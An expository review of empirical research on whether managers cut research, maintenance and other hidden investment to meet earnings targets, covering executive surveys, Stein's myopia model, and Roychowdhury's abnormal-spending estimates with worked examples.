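# Do managers cut research and other hidden investment to meet earnings targets? The empirical evidence

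## Earnings targets and why research spending is easy to cut

Listed companies must publish their profit regularly, which in the United States means every three months. Investors compare it with an earnings target, the profit they expected. Managers who expect to miss the target can close the gap by cutting spending. Spending is easier to cut when it lowers profit now, pays off years later and buys things that outsiders cannot easily observe. Research is the best-studied example of such hidden investment; others include maintenance, staff training and safety. Economists call giving up long-run value for better results today short-termism, or managerial myopia. They have disagreed since the 1980s about how common it is and whether it harms shareholders.

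### The targets

The profit figure that investors most often compare with a target is earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. A company with 100 million shares that earns $100 million has an EPS of $1.00. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, points out that investors mostly follow "Street" earnings, a version of profit that gives companies more discretion than the official accounting rules do. Cutting research ordinarily raises both Street earnings and profit under the official rules.

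The research focuses mainly on three targets, and Payne and Thomas test all of them in *The Torpedo Effect*. The first is zero, the line between a profit and a loss. The second is the company's profit a year earlier, usually in the same quarter, since many businesses are seasonal. The third is the analyst consensus, which is the mean or median of analysts' published profit forecasts for the company, as collected and reported by data services.

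Studies disagree about which of these targets matters most. The executives surveyed in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) ranked earnings in the same quarter of the previous year and the analyst consensus highest. Payne and Thomas cite older work in which avoiding a loss came first, and other work in which the analyst forecast became more important over time.

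Even "the forecast" can mean different numbers. To study investment, Terry uses the median forecast from the start of the financial year, while Payne and Thomas use the last single forecast before the announcement, typically about nine trading days old. Forecasts made far ahead tend to be too optimistic and then come down, so a company can miss the early forecast and beat the late one with the same result. This probably helps explain why companies normally beat the forecast. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, 84% of the companies that had reported third-quarter results by early November had beaten analysts' EPS estimates, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

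### What a miss costs

In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, then head of the US market regulator, described a large company that missed its earnings target by one cent and lost more than 6% of its stock-market value in a day. Payne and Thomas tested whether such cases are typical, using 87,870 quarterly results from 1985 to 2006. They measured each company's share return, relative to the market, over the three days around its announcement. Companies that missed the analyst forecast by one to three cents lost 1.4% on average, and those that missed by more lost 2.0%. Companies that hit the forecast or beat it by up to two cents gained 0.1%, and those that beat it by more gained 2.1%.

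Payne and Thomas conclude that there is little evidence of an extra penalty for a narrow miss. After they adjust for the size of the surprise and for differences between companies, narrow misses look no worse than wide ones, and in about 40% of narrow misses the shares beat the market. But a manager who is one cent short is choosing between barely missing and barely meeting the target, and share returns are about 1.6 percentage points lower for companies that barely miss. In the full model, a gap of one point remains that the size of the surprise does not explain. At the other two targets, zero and last year's profit, they found no reliable gap between barely missing and barely meeting.

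The average penalty across all misses, wide and narrow, also varies a good deal from quarter to quarter, so a manager deciding what to cut before a quarter ends does not know how large it will be. The data company FactSet tracks S&P 500 share prices from two days before an earnings announcement to two days after. For the second quarter of 2025, it put the average fall after a miss at 5.6%, against a five-year average of 2.4%. The fall was 4.9% for the first quarter of 2026, according to index.vn's *S&P 500 on pace to post its best quarterly results since 2021*. For the third quarter of 2026, MarketWatch reported a fall of only 1.1%, against a five-year average of 3.1%.

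Graham and colleagues suggest that missing a target by one cent can alarm investors because they believe most companies can "find the money" to reach it. A company that falls one or two cents short may therefore have undisclosed problems. If its managers guided analysts towards the target, missing it also suggests that they cannot predict their own business. Managers worry about their reputations and next jobs as well as the share price.

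### How the accounts treat research

In October 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, issued a standard requiring companies to deduct research and development costs from profit in the period in which they incur them. The board considered the future benefits of individual projects too uncertain for companies to record the spending as an asset, and it wanted to reduce the variety of practices then in use. By contrast, a company records a new factory or machine as an asset and deducts its cost in instalments, called depreciation, over the years in which it expects to use it.

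A hypothetical company has 100 million shares and pays tax at 21%, the US federal rate. Late in the year, its managers find that earnings will be a few cents per share below target. They consider saving $5 million by cancelling either research or the purchase of equipment that they would have depreciated evenly over ten years.

| Effect on this year's accounts | Cut $5 million of research | Cut $5 million of plant |
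|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Extra tax at 21% | $1,050,000 | $105,000 |
| Extra profit after tax | $3,950,000 | $395,000 |
| Extra EPS | 3.95 cents | 0.395 cents |

Both cuts save the same cash before tax, but the research cut adds about 4 cents to EPS, while the plant cut adds about 0.4 cents, assuming a full year of depreciation. The managers would have to cancel $50 million of plant spending to add 4 cents. The difference is larger for a quarterly target, because only a quarter of a year's depreciation would have fallen in the period. The plant cut then adds about 0.1 cents, while research cancelled within the quarter still adds nearly 4 cents.

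In the sample that Payne and Thomas used, 57% of the quarters that missed the analyst forecast missed it by four cents a share or less, so an extra four cents would often have been enough to meet it. The cut also wouldn't look dramatic from outside. Terry finds that research spending averages around 60% of profits in a sample of mostly larger US companies. If the company in the example earns $100 million and fits that average, its research budget is $60 million, and cutting that budget by about 8% raises profit by about 4%.

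Managers can also cut research spending quickly. Terry cites a government survey for 2008 in which materials, specialised equipment and facilities made up about 40% of what US companies spent on their own research, and staff the rest. A company can stop ordering supplies within weeks. Dismissing researchers saves more, but it takes longer and usually means paying severance.

The rule has exceptions. According to KPMG's accounting guide *Research and development* (2025), companies may record purchased equipment as an asset if they could later use it for something else. Postponing the purchase of a general-purpose laboratory instrument therefore reduces this year's expenses only slightly, while postponing a machine that fits only one project reduces them by its whole cost. Companies also record the cost of software for their own use as an asset once management has authorised and funded the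 project and completion is likely, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. A revised version of that test takes effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027.

Otherwise the 1974 treatment has changed little, and no replacement is close. In May 2026 the FASB voted not to add a research accounting project to its formal agenda for now, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026). Its staff are still studying the definition of research and what companies must disclose about it, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026).

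### Changing the business or changing the books

Cutting research to reach a target is a form of real earnings management, in which managers change what the company does to report a desired profit. Other forms include offering customers a discount in December so that they do not wait until January to buy, and putting off a repair.

Accrual earnings management changes the estimates and timing in a company's accounts without changing its operations. A company can assume that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. It can also decide that $50 million of machinery will last twelve and a half years instead of ten, which lowers annual depreciation from $5 million to $4 million and, in the example above, adds about 0.8 cents to EPS. These changes postpone deductions to later years.

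Adjusting the accounts usually does less harm to a company's long-run value than taking real actions, but the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed in 2003 said they preferred real actions. Graham and colleagues suspect that the Enron accounting scandal had left a stigma on anything resembling manipulation of the books. Auditors can also challenge an estimate of bad debts much more easily than a decision to run fewer experiments.

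Managers might lower reported research spending without cutting research, by moving its costs to another line in the accounts. Terry thinks this is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because most research costs would still reduce current profit whichever line they were on. Patent data offer a separate check, since they don't come from the profit statement.

### Stein's model

Managers may drop good projects to raise current profit even when investors know that they do this. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explains why with a model in which a company can raise this year's profit by sacrificing projects that would have earned more than its cost of capital. Investors cannot see how much it has sacrificed, but they can see profit, and higher profit today raises the share price because it helps to predict profit tomorrow. Investors work out how much managers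 usually inflate profit and subtract that amount, so they value the company correctly. But if one manager stopped inflating profit, investors would still subtract the usual amount, now from an accurate figure, and undervalue the company. Everyone therefore keeps inflating and nobody gains, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium a hidden project goes ahead only if each dollar invested returns at least (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r) dollars a year later, where r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares that managers will sell at today's price, and a is the weight that investors give to current profit when they forecast future profit. With r at 10% and π at zero, the required return is $1.10, which is the right one. If managers expect to sell a tenth of their shares and a is one half, it rises to about $1.83, so they turn down projects that would have earned 80% in a year.

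The weight *a* differs between companies. At a start-up whose future depends on a product that does not yet exist, current profit is a poor guide to later profit, so *a* is small and managers gain little by inflating current profit. Stein expected more pressure at mature companies.

The temptation to cut also depends on how easily investors can see the spending. They can easily identify a new factory, so managers cannot pass off cancelling one as good performance. Extra staff time for clients, one of Stein's own examples, disappears into general operating costs. Research falls in between, because US companies must disclose their total research spending but outsiders learn little about which projects it pays for. The model therefore implies that the worst cuts should fall on the spending that is least visible in the accounts, and Stein concluded that accounting data cannot refute many important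 kinds of myopia. So much of the evidence concerns research partly because companies deduct research spending from earnings at once, which makes it tempting to cut, and publish the total, which makes a cut measurable.

### Reading a cut

If a company reaches its earnings target by a cent in a year when its research spending fell, its managers may have cut research to reach the target. But a promising project may also have failed, leaving less research worth funding. Sales may have fallen and left the company short of cash, in which case it would have cut research even without a target. Or the managers may have stopped work that would never have been profitable.

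The economist Michael Jensen defended this last possibility in the 1980s, arguing that pressure from the stock market disciplines managers who would otherwise spend shareholders' money on projects they like. Stein observed that the same facts can support either view. For example, after investors buy out a company with borrowed money, it tends to reduce both costs and investment, which could mean less waste or the loss of good projects that the accounts list as expenses. In Terry's model of the whole economy, managers enjoy running large research programmes and would overspend on them, so boards penalise them for missing earnings targets, and the value of the company rises. Society can still lose, because the cuts leave other companies with less research to learn from. So evidence that a target caused a cut does not show whether the cut harmed shareholders or society.

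To separate pressure from failed projects and cash shortages, many researchers compare companies just above and just below an earnings threshold. Companies that land a cent either side of the consensus forecast should have had similar amounts of cash and similar luck with their projects, since neither changes abruptly at the forecast. But any company that spends less on research, for whatever reason, reports more profit and so tends to land higher, which makes research spending slope down gradually as earnings rise relative to the target. Terry therefore fits one line to the companies below the target and another to those above it, and checks for a sudden drop in research spending at the target. Such a drop would be expected if companies cut research under pressure to meet the target, but not if they cut it because they were short of cash.

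The step still doesn't measure how much a target affects research, because companies do not fall on one side of the line at random. Managers push them over it, which is why reported profits bunch just above forecasts. Terry calls the step a "detection mechanism". An opportunistic cut does less harm to stronger companies, so they are over-represented among those that just meet the target. The step is also larger when managers know more than outsiders about how the year is going, because they can then hit the target more precisely, so a large step may reflect this precision more than the damage done by the cuts.

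Other researchers look for events that raise the pressure on managers for reasons unrelated to their companies' research. A regulator may order some companies to report more often, or shares that an executive received years ago may become saleable on a date fixed in advance. The researchers then compare the change in spending at the affected companies with the change over the same period at similar, unaffected companies. A recession or a run of failed experiments should affect both groups equally, so the comparison removes its effect. This works only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and if the event changed nothing else that affects research. More frequent reporting, for instance, might expose waste as well as create pressure, because it gives investors more information.

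Researchers can't use either method to distinguish good projects from bad ones. To do that, they have to follow the companies for some years after the cut and see whether patents, profits or injury rates got worse.

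## What 401 financial executives said they would do to hit a target

Company accounts can show that research spending fell, but not why managers cut it. In the autumn of 2003, Graham and colleagues asked managers directly. Most were chief financial officers (CFOs), the executives who produce a company's accounts.

### Who answered

Graham and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and approached a few more through two university forums. They received 267 replies online, a response rate of 8.4%. They also left paper copies on the chairs at a conference in New York that November, and 134 people, about a fifth of those there, filled one in. The combined response rate was 10.4%, within the range of three similar surveys of the period, which had rates between 9% and 16%.

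The survey drew replies from 401 companies, but the main percentages are based on fewer answers. Seven replies were incomplete, 46 came from private companies and 36 came from companies that did not say whether they were public or private. That left 312 public companies, of which about 300 answered most questions. With 300 answers, chance alone can move a percentage by about five points either way.

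These companies were larger, more profitable and more creditworthy than the average listed company, and a quarter of the whole sample had sales of at least $5 billion. The survey is therefore weak evidence about start-ups or companies close to failure.

Graham and colleagues also interviewed 20 of the 24 executives they approached, for 40 to 90 minutes each. They chose the executives for variety, not at random, and most worked at very large companies, with median sales of about $23.6 billion.

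### Nine ways to close a gap

The main question described a company that, near the end of a quarter, looks likely to miss its earnings target. Executives then rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed, on a five-point scale, that their own company "might" take each of nine steps, all within the accounting rules.

| Step | Type | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending | Real | 79.9% | 11.2% |
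| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | Real | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| Record revenue this quarter instead of next, if either is justified | Accounting | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy more this quarter | Real | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | Accounting | 27.9% | 50.5% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Accounting | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| Sell investments or assets to record a gain | Real | 20.2% | 61.3% |
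| Buy back shares | Real | 12.4% | 68.5% |
| Alter accounting assumptions | Accounting | 7.9% | 78.2% |

The 79.9% is the share of executives who said their company would cut some kind of discretionary spending, not necessarily research. The questionnaire listed research, advertising and maintenance as examples, followed by "etc.", so an executive who would cut only advertising could truthfully agree. In the interviews, executives mentioned travel budgets and software alongside research and hiring. The option also included nothing about harm to the company, so agreement could mean trimming waste, which Jensen would have welcomed.

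The 55.3% of executives who would delay a project are better evidence of short-termism, because they accepted that the delay would cost the company something. But the project need not involve research, the loss is small by definition, and the project may still go ahead later.

Graham and colleagues reported that executives preferred real to accrual earnings management, based on a higher average rating for the five real steps than for the four accounting ones. The two kinds of spending restraint at the top of the table account for the whole difference. On a scale from −2 to +2, the other three real steps average −0.63, the same as the accounting steps. So the executives were willing to spend less, but they were no more willing to discount goods or sell assets than to adjust the accounts.

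Fewer executives may have said they would use accounting choices to hit a target because of the stigma left by Enron and because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required executives of public companies to certify their accounts. Graham and colleagues accept that managers may have stopped making aggressive accounting choices or merely stopped admitting to them. Among private companies, 52.3% said they might draw on reserves, nearly twice the share among public companies, which is consistent with the new scrutiny having had an effect. But even in a 1990 survey by Bruns and Merchant, managers considered it more ethical to influence profit through operating decisions than through accounting. The scandals therefore cast more doubt on the 7.9% who said they would alter accounting assumptions than on the 79.9% who said they would cut spending.

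The list also left out a common alternative, lowering the target. About 81% of the companies gave at least some earnings guidance, and most of the interviewed CFOs guided analysts to a figure below the company's internal goal. A company that succeeds at this may seldom face the last-minute shortfall described in the question.

### A good project that would cause a miss

A second hypothetical question specified how good the investment was. Near the end of the quarter, a company whose cost of capital is 12% finds a new project that returns 16% and is no riskier than the rest of its business. The analyst consensus is $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's EPS by ten cents. Executives gave the probability that their company would go ahead in each of four situations, choosing from 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. There were 284 answers from public companies.

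| EPS without the project | EPS with it | Average chance of investing | Answered 40% or less | Answered 60% or 80% | Answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 13% | 42% | 45% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 39% | 43% | 17% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 45% | 35% | 19% |

The average chance of investing fell by 21 percentage points when the project would make the company miss a consensus it would otherwise have met. This is the most informative result in the survey because the same people judged the same project and only the company's earnings changed. A failed experiment or a lack of worthwhile research can't explain the drop.

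Even when executives expected no miss, their average probability of taking the project was only 80%. Graham and colleagues suggest that some managers wanted to beat the consensus, not just meet it, or wanted a cushion against bad news before the quarter ended. Others may have required a return above 16%. But a higher required return would make an executive more reluctant in all four situations, so it does not explain the fall from 80% to 59%.

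When a valuable project would make the company miss the consensus, 66% of respondents put the chance of investing at 60% or higher, and only 10% put it at zero. Although 82% were less than certain to invest, so were 55% when the project threatened no miss. Taken at face value, the average stated probabilities mean that companies would start about 80 of every 100 such projects when they could still meet the consensus, and about 59 when investing would make them miss it. The published text treats the 59% as the share of executives who would take the project, but it is an average of their stated probabilities. In the abstract of a draft dated January 2005, Graham and colleagues wrote that most managers would avoid starting a valuable project if it meant missing the consensus. The answers do not support that sentence, and it does not appear in the published abstract.

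The value lost by rejecting the project depends on its size and length, which the question did not specify. Suppose the company has 100 million shares and the project's entire cost is the ten cents a share, or $10 million after tax. The project adds about $0.4 million to the company's value if it pays back its cost plus 16% after one year, and about $3.3 million if it pays 16% a year forever.

The fall in the share price after a miss could be much larger. At 17 times earnings, the median in the survey, a company earning $1.90 a share is worth about $3.2 billion. In Payne and Thomas's data, companies that missed the forecast by more than three cents did 2.1 percentage points worse over three days than companies that just met it. For this company, that difference is about $68 million. Part of the fall might reverse once investors learned about the project. But a manager who expects such a reaction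 has a strong reason to refuse the project, and many of the executives considered giving up long-run value the lesser evil.

### Why the missing rebound matters

The chance of investing fell to 52% when the company was heading for $1.40 and analysts expected $1.90. A company in that position will miss the target whether or not it invests, so if managers cared only about meeting the target, the chance should have returned to about 80%. Graham and colleagues had expected more managers to accept the project in this case and called the result surprising. Only 12% of respondents were more willing to invest at $1.40 than at $1.80.

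Several explanations are possible. Investors punish wide misses more than narrow ones, so falling another ten cents short may still hurt. Executives also compare profit with the same quarter of the previous year, a figure the question did not supply. A company 50 cents below forecast may be short of cash or unsure of its future, in which case caution about new projects is reasonable. Because respondents saw all four situations together, some may simply have chosen a lower answer each time the profit got worse.

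The target still seems to matter in itself. The chance of investing fell by 21 percentage points over the first ten cents below the consensus, by 4 over the next ten cents, and by only 3 over the next 40. If managers simply disliked lower profit, the decline would have been more even. Most likely, they become cautious when they might miss the target and stay cautious once they are certain to miss it. If so, researchers who compare companies just above a target with companies just below it will underestimate the effect of earnings pressure, because the pressure leads both groups to invest less.

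### The 78% who would pay for smooth earnings

The published abstract reports that 78% of the sample "admits to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings". The figure comes from a question about how large a sacrifice in value the company would make to avoid a bumpy earnings path. Of the executives, 22% said none, 52% a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. Two-thirds of the 78% thus chose the smallest sacrifice, and the questionnaire did not define "small". Asking "how large" may also have encouraged people to name some sacrifice. The executives were describing what their companies would do, but the abstract's wording suggests that they had already done it.

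Smoothing earnings is also different from cutting research to reach a target. One executive described a company that unexpectedly gained $400 million on a sale. It bought financial contracts that spread the gain over ten quarters, at $40 million a quarter. The contracts cost money, but the company did not have to give up any projects to pay for them.

Shareholders also may not lose when a company pays for smoother earnings. In the survey, 57.1% of executives said that smooth earnings reduce the return investors demand. If they are right, paying a little for smoother earnings may make a company worth more, much as buying insurance may. For these reasons, the 78% figure is weaker evidence about hidden investment than the answers to the project question.

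In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) described the same survey in stronger terms, writing that 78% of executives would "destroy" value for smooth earnings. They also claimed that companies trying to hit targets destroy more value than the well-known accounting frauds did. But the executives didn't estimate their sacrifices in dollars, so we can't tell from their answers which loss was larger.

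### Differences between companies

Graham and colleagues also split the answers by type of company. The table shows the share of executives in each group who agreed they would take each of the two spending steps.

| Comparison | Would cut discretionary spending | Would delay a project |
|---|---|---|
| Technology / other | 90.0% / 78.8%* | 71.8% / 52.8%* |
| Private / public | 86.4% / 79.9% | 59.1% / 55.3% |
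| Unprofitable / profitable | 82.9% / 78.8% | 70.7% / 50.7%** |
| Lower / higher credit rating | 73.6% / 78.3% | 65.9% / 44.5%** |

One asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups did not differ. Two asterisks mark significance at the 1% level.

Technology companies, mainly software and biotechnology, are the most interesting group because many of them depend on research, though the survey included only about 40. Graham and colleagues divided the companies in 15 ways, and only the split between technology and other companies showed a significant difference in willingness to cut discretionary spending. One such result in 15 could easily be luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because technology companies also differed on other questions. They were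 more willing to delay projects, and 92% of them would give up some value for smooth earnings, against 76% of other companies. When the project in the hypothetical question would cause a miss, their average chance of investing was 50.6%, against 61.2% for other companies. That gap is significant only at the 10% level, but a similar one at $1.80 a share is significant at the 5% level.

Companies that gave analysts a lot of guidance were also less likely to take the project when it would cause a miss (56.0% versus 64.3%). The difference is significant at the 5% level. It would make sense if managers find it especially embarrassing to miss a forecast they encouraged.

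Executives at unprofitable companies and at companies with weaker credit were much more willing to delay a project, but not reliably more willing to cut discretionary spending. They may have wanted to conserve cash as well as meet the earnings target, since a company that struggles to borrow has good reason to postpone a project in a poor quarter.

The figure for private companies corresponds to about 38 of 44 answers, too few to support a firm conclusion. It is 6.5 points higher than the figure for public companies, but the gap is not statistically significant. A rough 95% range for the true gap runs from 5 points lower to 18 points higher. Private companies also have earnings targets. Almost 70% of them said that meeting targets helps them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 26.5% of public companies. Comparing what private and public companies actually invest is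 a better test of whether the stock market makes a difference.

### What the interviewed executives had done

Eighteen of the 20 executives acknowledged a conflict between delivering earnings now and making the best long-run decisions, and several described real sacrifices. The CFO of a research-intensive company told Graham and colleagues about two "triggers" tied to the earnings range the company had given analysts. If EPS looked likely to fall below the range, the company cancelled or postponed research projects, including ones it expected to be worth more than they cost. If EPS looked likely to exceed the range, it put the surplus into research. When asked why the company did not fund every worthwhile project, the CFO said the market expected a certain growth in EPS each year.

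One CFO's company would put off maintenance to meet a target, even if the equipment then needed replacing sooner. It had also dismissed trained staff it might have done better to keep. Another company patched up a plant over several years, although refurbishing it all at once would have been worth more. Outsiders would find it hard to detect the skipped maintenance, because companies do not normally report it.

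The clearest case comes from the 2006 paper, for which the number of interviews had risen to 22. An executive at a prominent company said that it had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them, but that it went ahead with only two because the CFO was worried about missing the next few quarters' targets.

These examples involve actual decisions, unlike the questionnaire answers, but a few accounts from hand-picked executives cannot show how often such decisions happen. The research triggers also suggest that some of the lost spending comes back in good years, so the damage might be a delay rather than a permanent loss.

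In the survey, 82.2% agreed that meeting targets supports the share price and 77.4% that it helps management's reputation, but only 40.1% that it helps employees earn bonuses. Several interviewed executives said their companies tied bonuses to internal goals set above the analyst consensus, so meeting the consensus did not guarantee a bonus. Executives may also find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about their own pay.

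### From intention to action

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions, and that executives may repeat what they learned at business school. They also suggest that their figures could be a lower bound, since people are reluctant to admit to reducing their company's value.

That argument holds only if executives find the behaviour embarrassing, and many did not. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed thought that every company would or should take such steps, provided they were within the accounting rules and the sacrifice was not too large. People have little reason to hide what they regard as competent management, and some may exaggerate it. So the true figures could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

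The low response rate adds to the uncertainty, because executives who felt strongly about earnings pressure may have been more likely to reply. Graham and colleagues found no important differences between early and late replies, between the 129 respondents who named their company and those who stayed anonymous, or between the email and conference groups. These checks are mildly reassuring, but they compare only people who answered, so they don't show what the other 90% would have said.

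The answers also leave out most of the information needed to estimate the total effect on research. An estimate would require knowing how often companies near the end of a quarter a few cents a share short of their earnings target, how much research they then cut, and whether they restore it later. Company accounts contain some of this information, and many researchers have started with companies that report a very small profit.

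### A later survey

Eight years after the first survey, three of its researchers and a fourth colleague asked CFOs how common earnings management was among companies in general (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013, *Earnings Quality*). In October 2011 they emailed invitations to about 10,300 addresses and received 558 replies, a rate of 5.4%. Their main results come from 169 CFOs of public companies. On average, these CFOs estimated that about 20% of companies manage earnings in any given period to misrepresent their performance, and that such companies typically alter EPS by about 10%. They thought 60% of this activity raised profit and 40% lowered it, presumably in part to save profit for a later period.

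The 20% is compatible with the 79.9% from 2003 because the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure is the share of executives who said their company might cut spending if it were about to miss a target, and most companies are not in that position at any one time. The later figure is an estimate of the share of companies misrepresenting their results. A company that cuts research spending and accurately reports the resulting profit might not count.

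CFOs may answer more frankly about other companies than about their own, but they have to guess. They told Dichev and colleagues that outsiders have difficulty detecting earnings management. Their estimate of its size, 10% of earnings, also suggests they had in mind something larger than a last-minute cut. On earnings of $1.90 a share, 10% is 19 cents, whereas four cents would have been enough to meet the forecast in most of the quarters when Payne and Thomas's companies missed it.

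## Spending at companies that report a very small profit

Companies report fewer tiny losses and more tiny profits than one would expect. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, showed this by sorting companies into narrow bands according to their profit relative to their size. If nobody interfered with the figures, the number of companies in each band should be close to the average of the two neighbouring bands. But the band just below zero held fewer companies than expected, and the band just above it held more. There were also fewer small decreases in profit from the previous year than expected, and more small increases.

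Burgstahler and Dichev concluded that managers turn small losses into small profits. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, offers two possible reasons. Suppliers may tighten credit terms after a loss, and a loss can bring a company closer to breaking its loan conditions.

The jump at zero doesn't show how managers achieved a small profit. They may have changed an accounting estimate or cancelled research. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) point out in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* that a clear goal, such as reporting a profit, can also lead staff to work harder, so managers may have done nothing questionable. To find out whether companies cut hidden investment, researchers have to look at the spending itself.

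In 1991, Baber, Fairfield and Haggard tested whether companies spend less on research when the spending threatens their ability to report a positive or rising profit. Roychowdhury cites their results as evidence that companies do. He then extended the question to all discretionary spending, and to discounts and production.

### Predicting normal spending

Nobody can observe what a company would have spent if it had no earnings target. Roychowdhury estimates it from sales, using a formula that he fits separately to each industry in each year:

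D/A = a₀ + a₁ × (1/A) + b × (S/A) + e

D is this year's discretionary spending, which Roychowdhury defines as research, advertising, and selling, general and administrative costs. A is the company's total assets at the start of the year, and S is the previous year's sales. The residual, e, which he calls abnormal spending, is the gap between what the company spent and what the rest of the formula predicts. A negative residual means the company spent less than the usual relationship between sales and spending in its industry predicts.

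He uses last year's sales because managers may inflate this year's. If a company persuaded customers to buy in December instead of January, its spending would look low relative to this year's sales even though it had cut nothing.

Roychowdhury fitted the formula to 21,758 annual results from 4,252 companies between 1987 and 2001, leaving out banks and regulated industries. The coefficients, averaged over 416 combinations of industry and year, are 0.1524 for a₀, 2.748 for a₁ (with assets in millions of dollars) and 0.1596 for b. An extra dollar of sales last year goes with about 16 cents of extra discretionary spending this year.

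For example, a hypothetical company starts the year with assets of $100 million and had sales of $120 million last year. With the average coefficients, its predicted spending is 0.1524 + 2.748/100 + 0.1596 × 1.2 = 0.371 of its assets, or $37.1 million. It spends $33.0 million, so its abnormal spending is −$4.1 million, or −4.1% of assets.

Roychowdhury then picks out the companies most likely to have avoided a loss on purpose, those whose profit was at least zero but less than 0.5% of assets. The invented company would be among them if it reported a profit of $0.3 million. The real data include 503 such annual results from 450 companies. The median company in this group had assets of about $153 million, so its profit was below about $0.8 million.

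### The gap in spending

For each year, Roychowdhury compared abnormal spending at small-profit companies with abnormal spending at other companies, adjusting for size, profit and the ratio of market value to book value, a rough measure of expected growth. He then averaged the 15 yearly estimates. He made the comparison twice, once with all other companies and once with only those whose profit or loss was no more than 7.5% of assets.

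| Abnormal amount at small-profit companies, as % of assets | Compared with all others | Compared with others near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary spending | −5.91 (t = −4.35) | −1.78 (t = −2.21) |
| Production costs | +4.97 (t = 4.99) | +2.75 (t = 2.94) |
| Cash flow from operations | −2.00 (t = −3.05) | −1.69 (t = −3.73) |
| Research alone | −0.82 (t = −1.93) | not reported |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The gap in discretionary spending is significant in both comparisons. The gap in research alone is just short of significant, and it makes up only about a seventh of the total. Most of the gap is therefore in advertising and overheads. Overheads include staff training and maintenance, which are hidden investment, but also office rent and executive salaries.

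The 5.91% is too large to be a plausible estimate of what managers cut to avoid a loss. For the median small-profit company, it comes to about $9 million. If managers had cut that much to report a profit below $0.8 million, the company would otherwise have lost about $8 million or more before tax. If only half the companies in the window had cut anything, those companies would have had to cut twice as much. The comparison with companies near zero gives a more believable $2.7 million, but that is still more than three times the $0.8 million profit limit for the median company.

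### Discounts and overproduction

The other rows of the table concern two more ways of avoiding a loss. One is to offer discounts that bring in extra sales before the year ends. Each extra sale adds to profit, but the company earns less per dollar of sales, so its production costs look high and its cash flow looks low relative to sales.

A manufacturer can also raise its reported profit by making more than it expects to sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year. If it makes and sells a million units, each is assigned $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 1.25 million units and still sells a million, each is assigned only $8. The company then deducts $8 million of fixed cost from this year's profit and leaves the other $2 million in the value of its unsold stock. Profit rises by $2 million, although the company has spent extra cash on goods that nobody has bought.

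Roychowdhury measures production costs as the cost of goods sold plus the change in inventory, so the measure includes unsold units. He found high production costs at small-profit companies, particularly manufacturers, the only ones that can overproduce. Inventories had also grown unusually fast. He didn't find unusual growth in the money customers owed, which might have been a sign of generous credit.

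In Japan, too, companies with small profits cut discretionary spending and overproduced, according to *Japanese Firms' Real Activities Earnings Management to Avoid Losses* (Pan, 2009). But they also made accounting choices that lowered their profit. Companies struggling to stay above zero would have little reason to do this unless they had overshot the target and were saving the surplus for a later year.

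The production result is weaker corroboration than it seems. If two companies have the same sales and profit, the one whose goods cost it more must be spending less on something else, often overheads. Across Roychowdhury's whole sample, abnormal production costs and abnormal discretionary spending have a correlation of −0.63. He thinks this is probably because managers use both methods at once. But a discount retailer with thin margins and little advertising would show high production costs and low discretionary spending every year without managing its earnings.

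Roychowdhury also tested the analyst consensus forecast as the target. Companies that beat the final forecast by one cent had lower discretionary spending than similarly profitable companies, by 1.66% of assets, a difference only just significant at the 5% level (t = −2.09). When he instead used the forecast from before the end of the financial year, which managers could have seen in time to cut spending, the results were barely significant even at the 10% level.

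### What else a low residual can mean

On average, the formula explains 38% of the variation in discretionary spending within an industry and year. The residual includes the effects of everything the formula omits, such as each company's strategy. The market value of small-profit companies averaged 1.6 times book value, compared with 2.75 for other companies, so investors expected less growth from them. A company with few new products to develop has good reason to spend less on research, and Roychowdhury's adjustment for growth prospects may account for only part of this.

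Spending that falls with sales can also look like a cut made to reach a target. Suppose the invented company's sales dropped from $120 million last year to $100 million this year, and its managers reduced overheads in proportion. Applying the same coefficients to this year's sales instead of last year's would lower predicted spending from $37.1 million to $33.9 million, and abnormal spending would shrink from −$4.1 million to −$0.9 million. More than three-quarters of the apparent cut would be an ordinary response to lower sales. Falling sales are also likely to shrink a company's profits towards zero, which is where Roychowdhury looks for manipulation.

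He tried to deal with this by pairing each company with the one in its industry whose profit had been closest the year before. The gap in discretionary spending narrowed from 5.9% to 4.6% of assets and remained significant. Poor past performance is therefore less likely to explain the result, but the pairing does not account for a fall in sales during the year itself.

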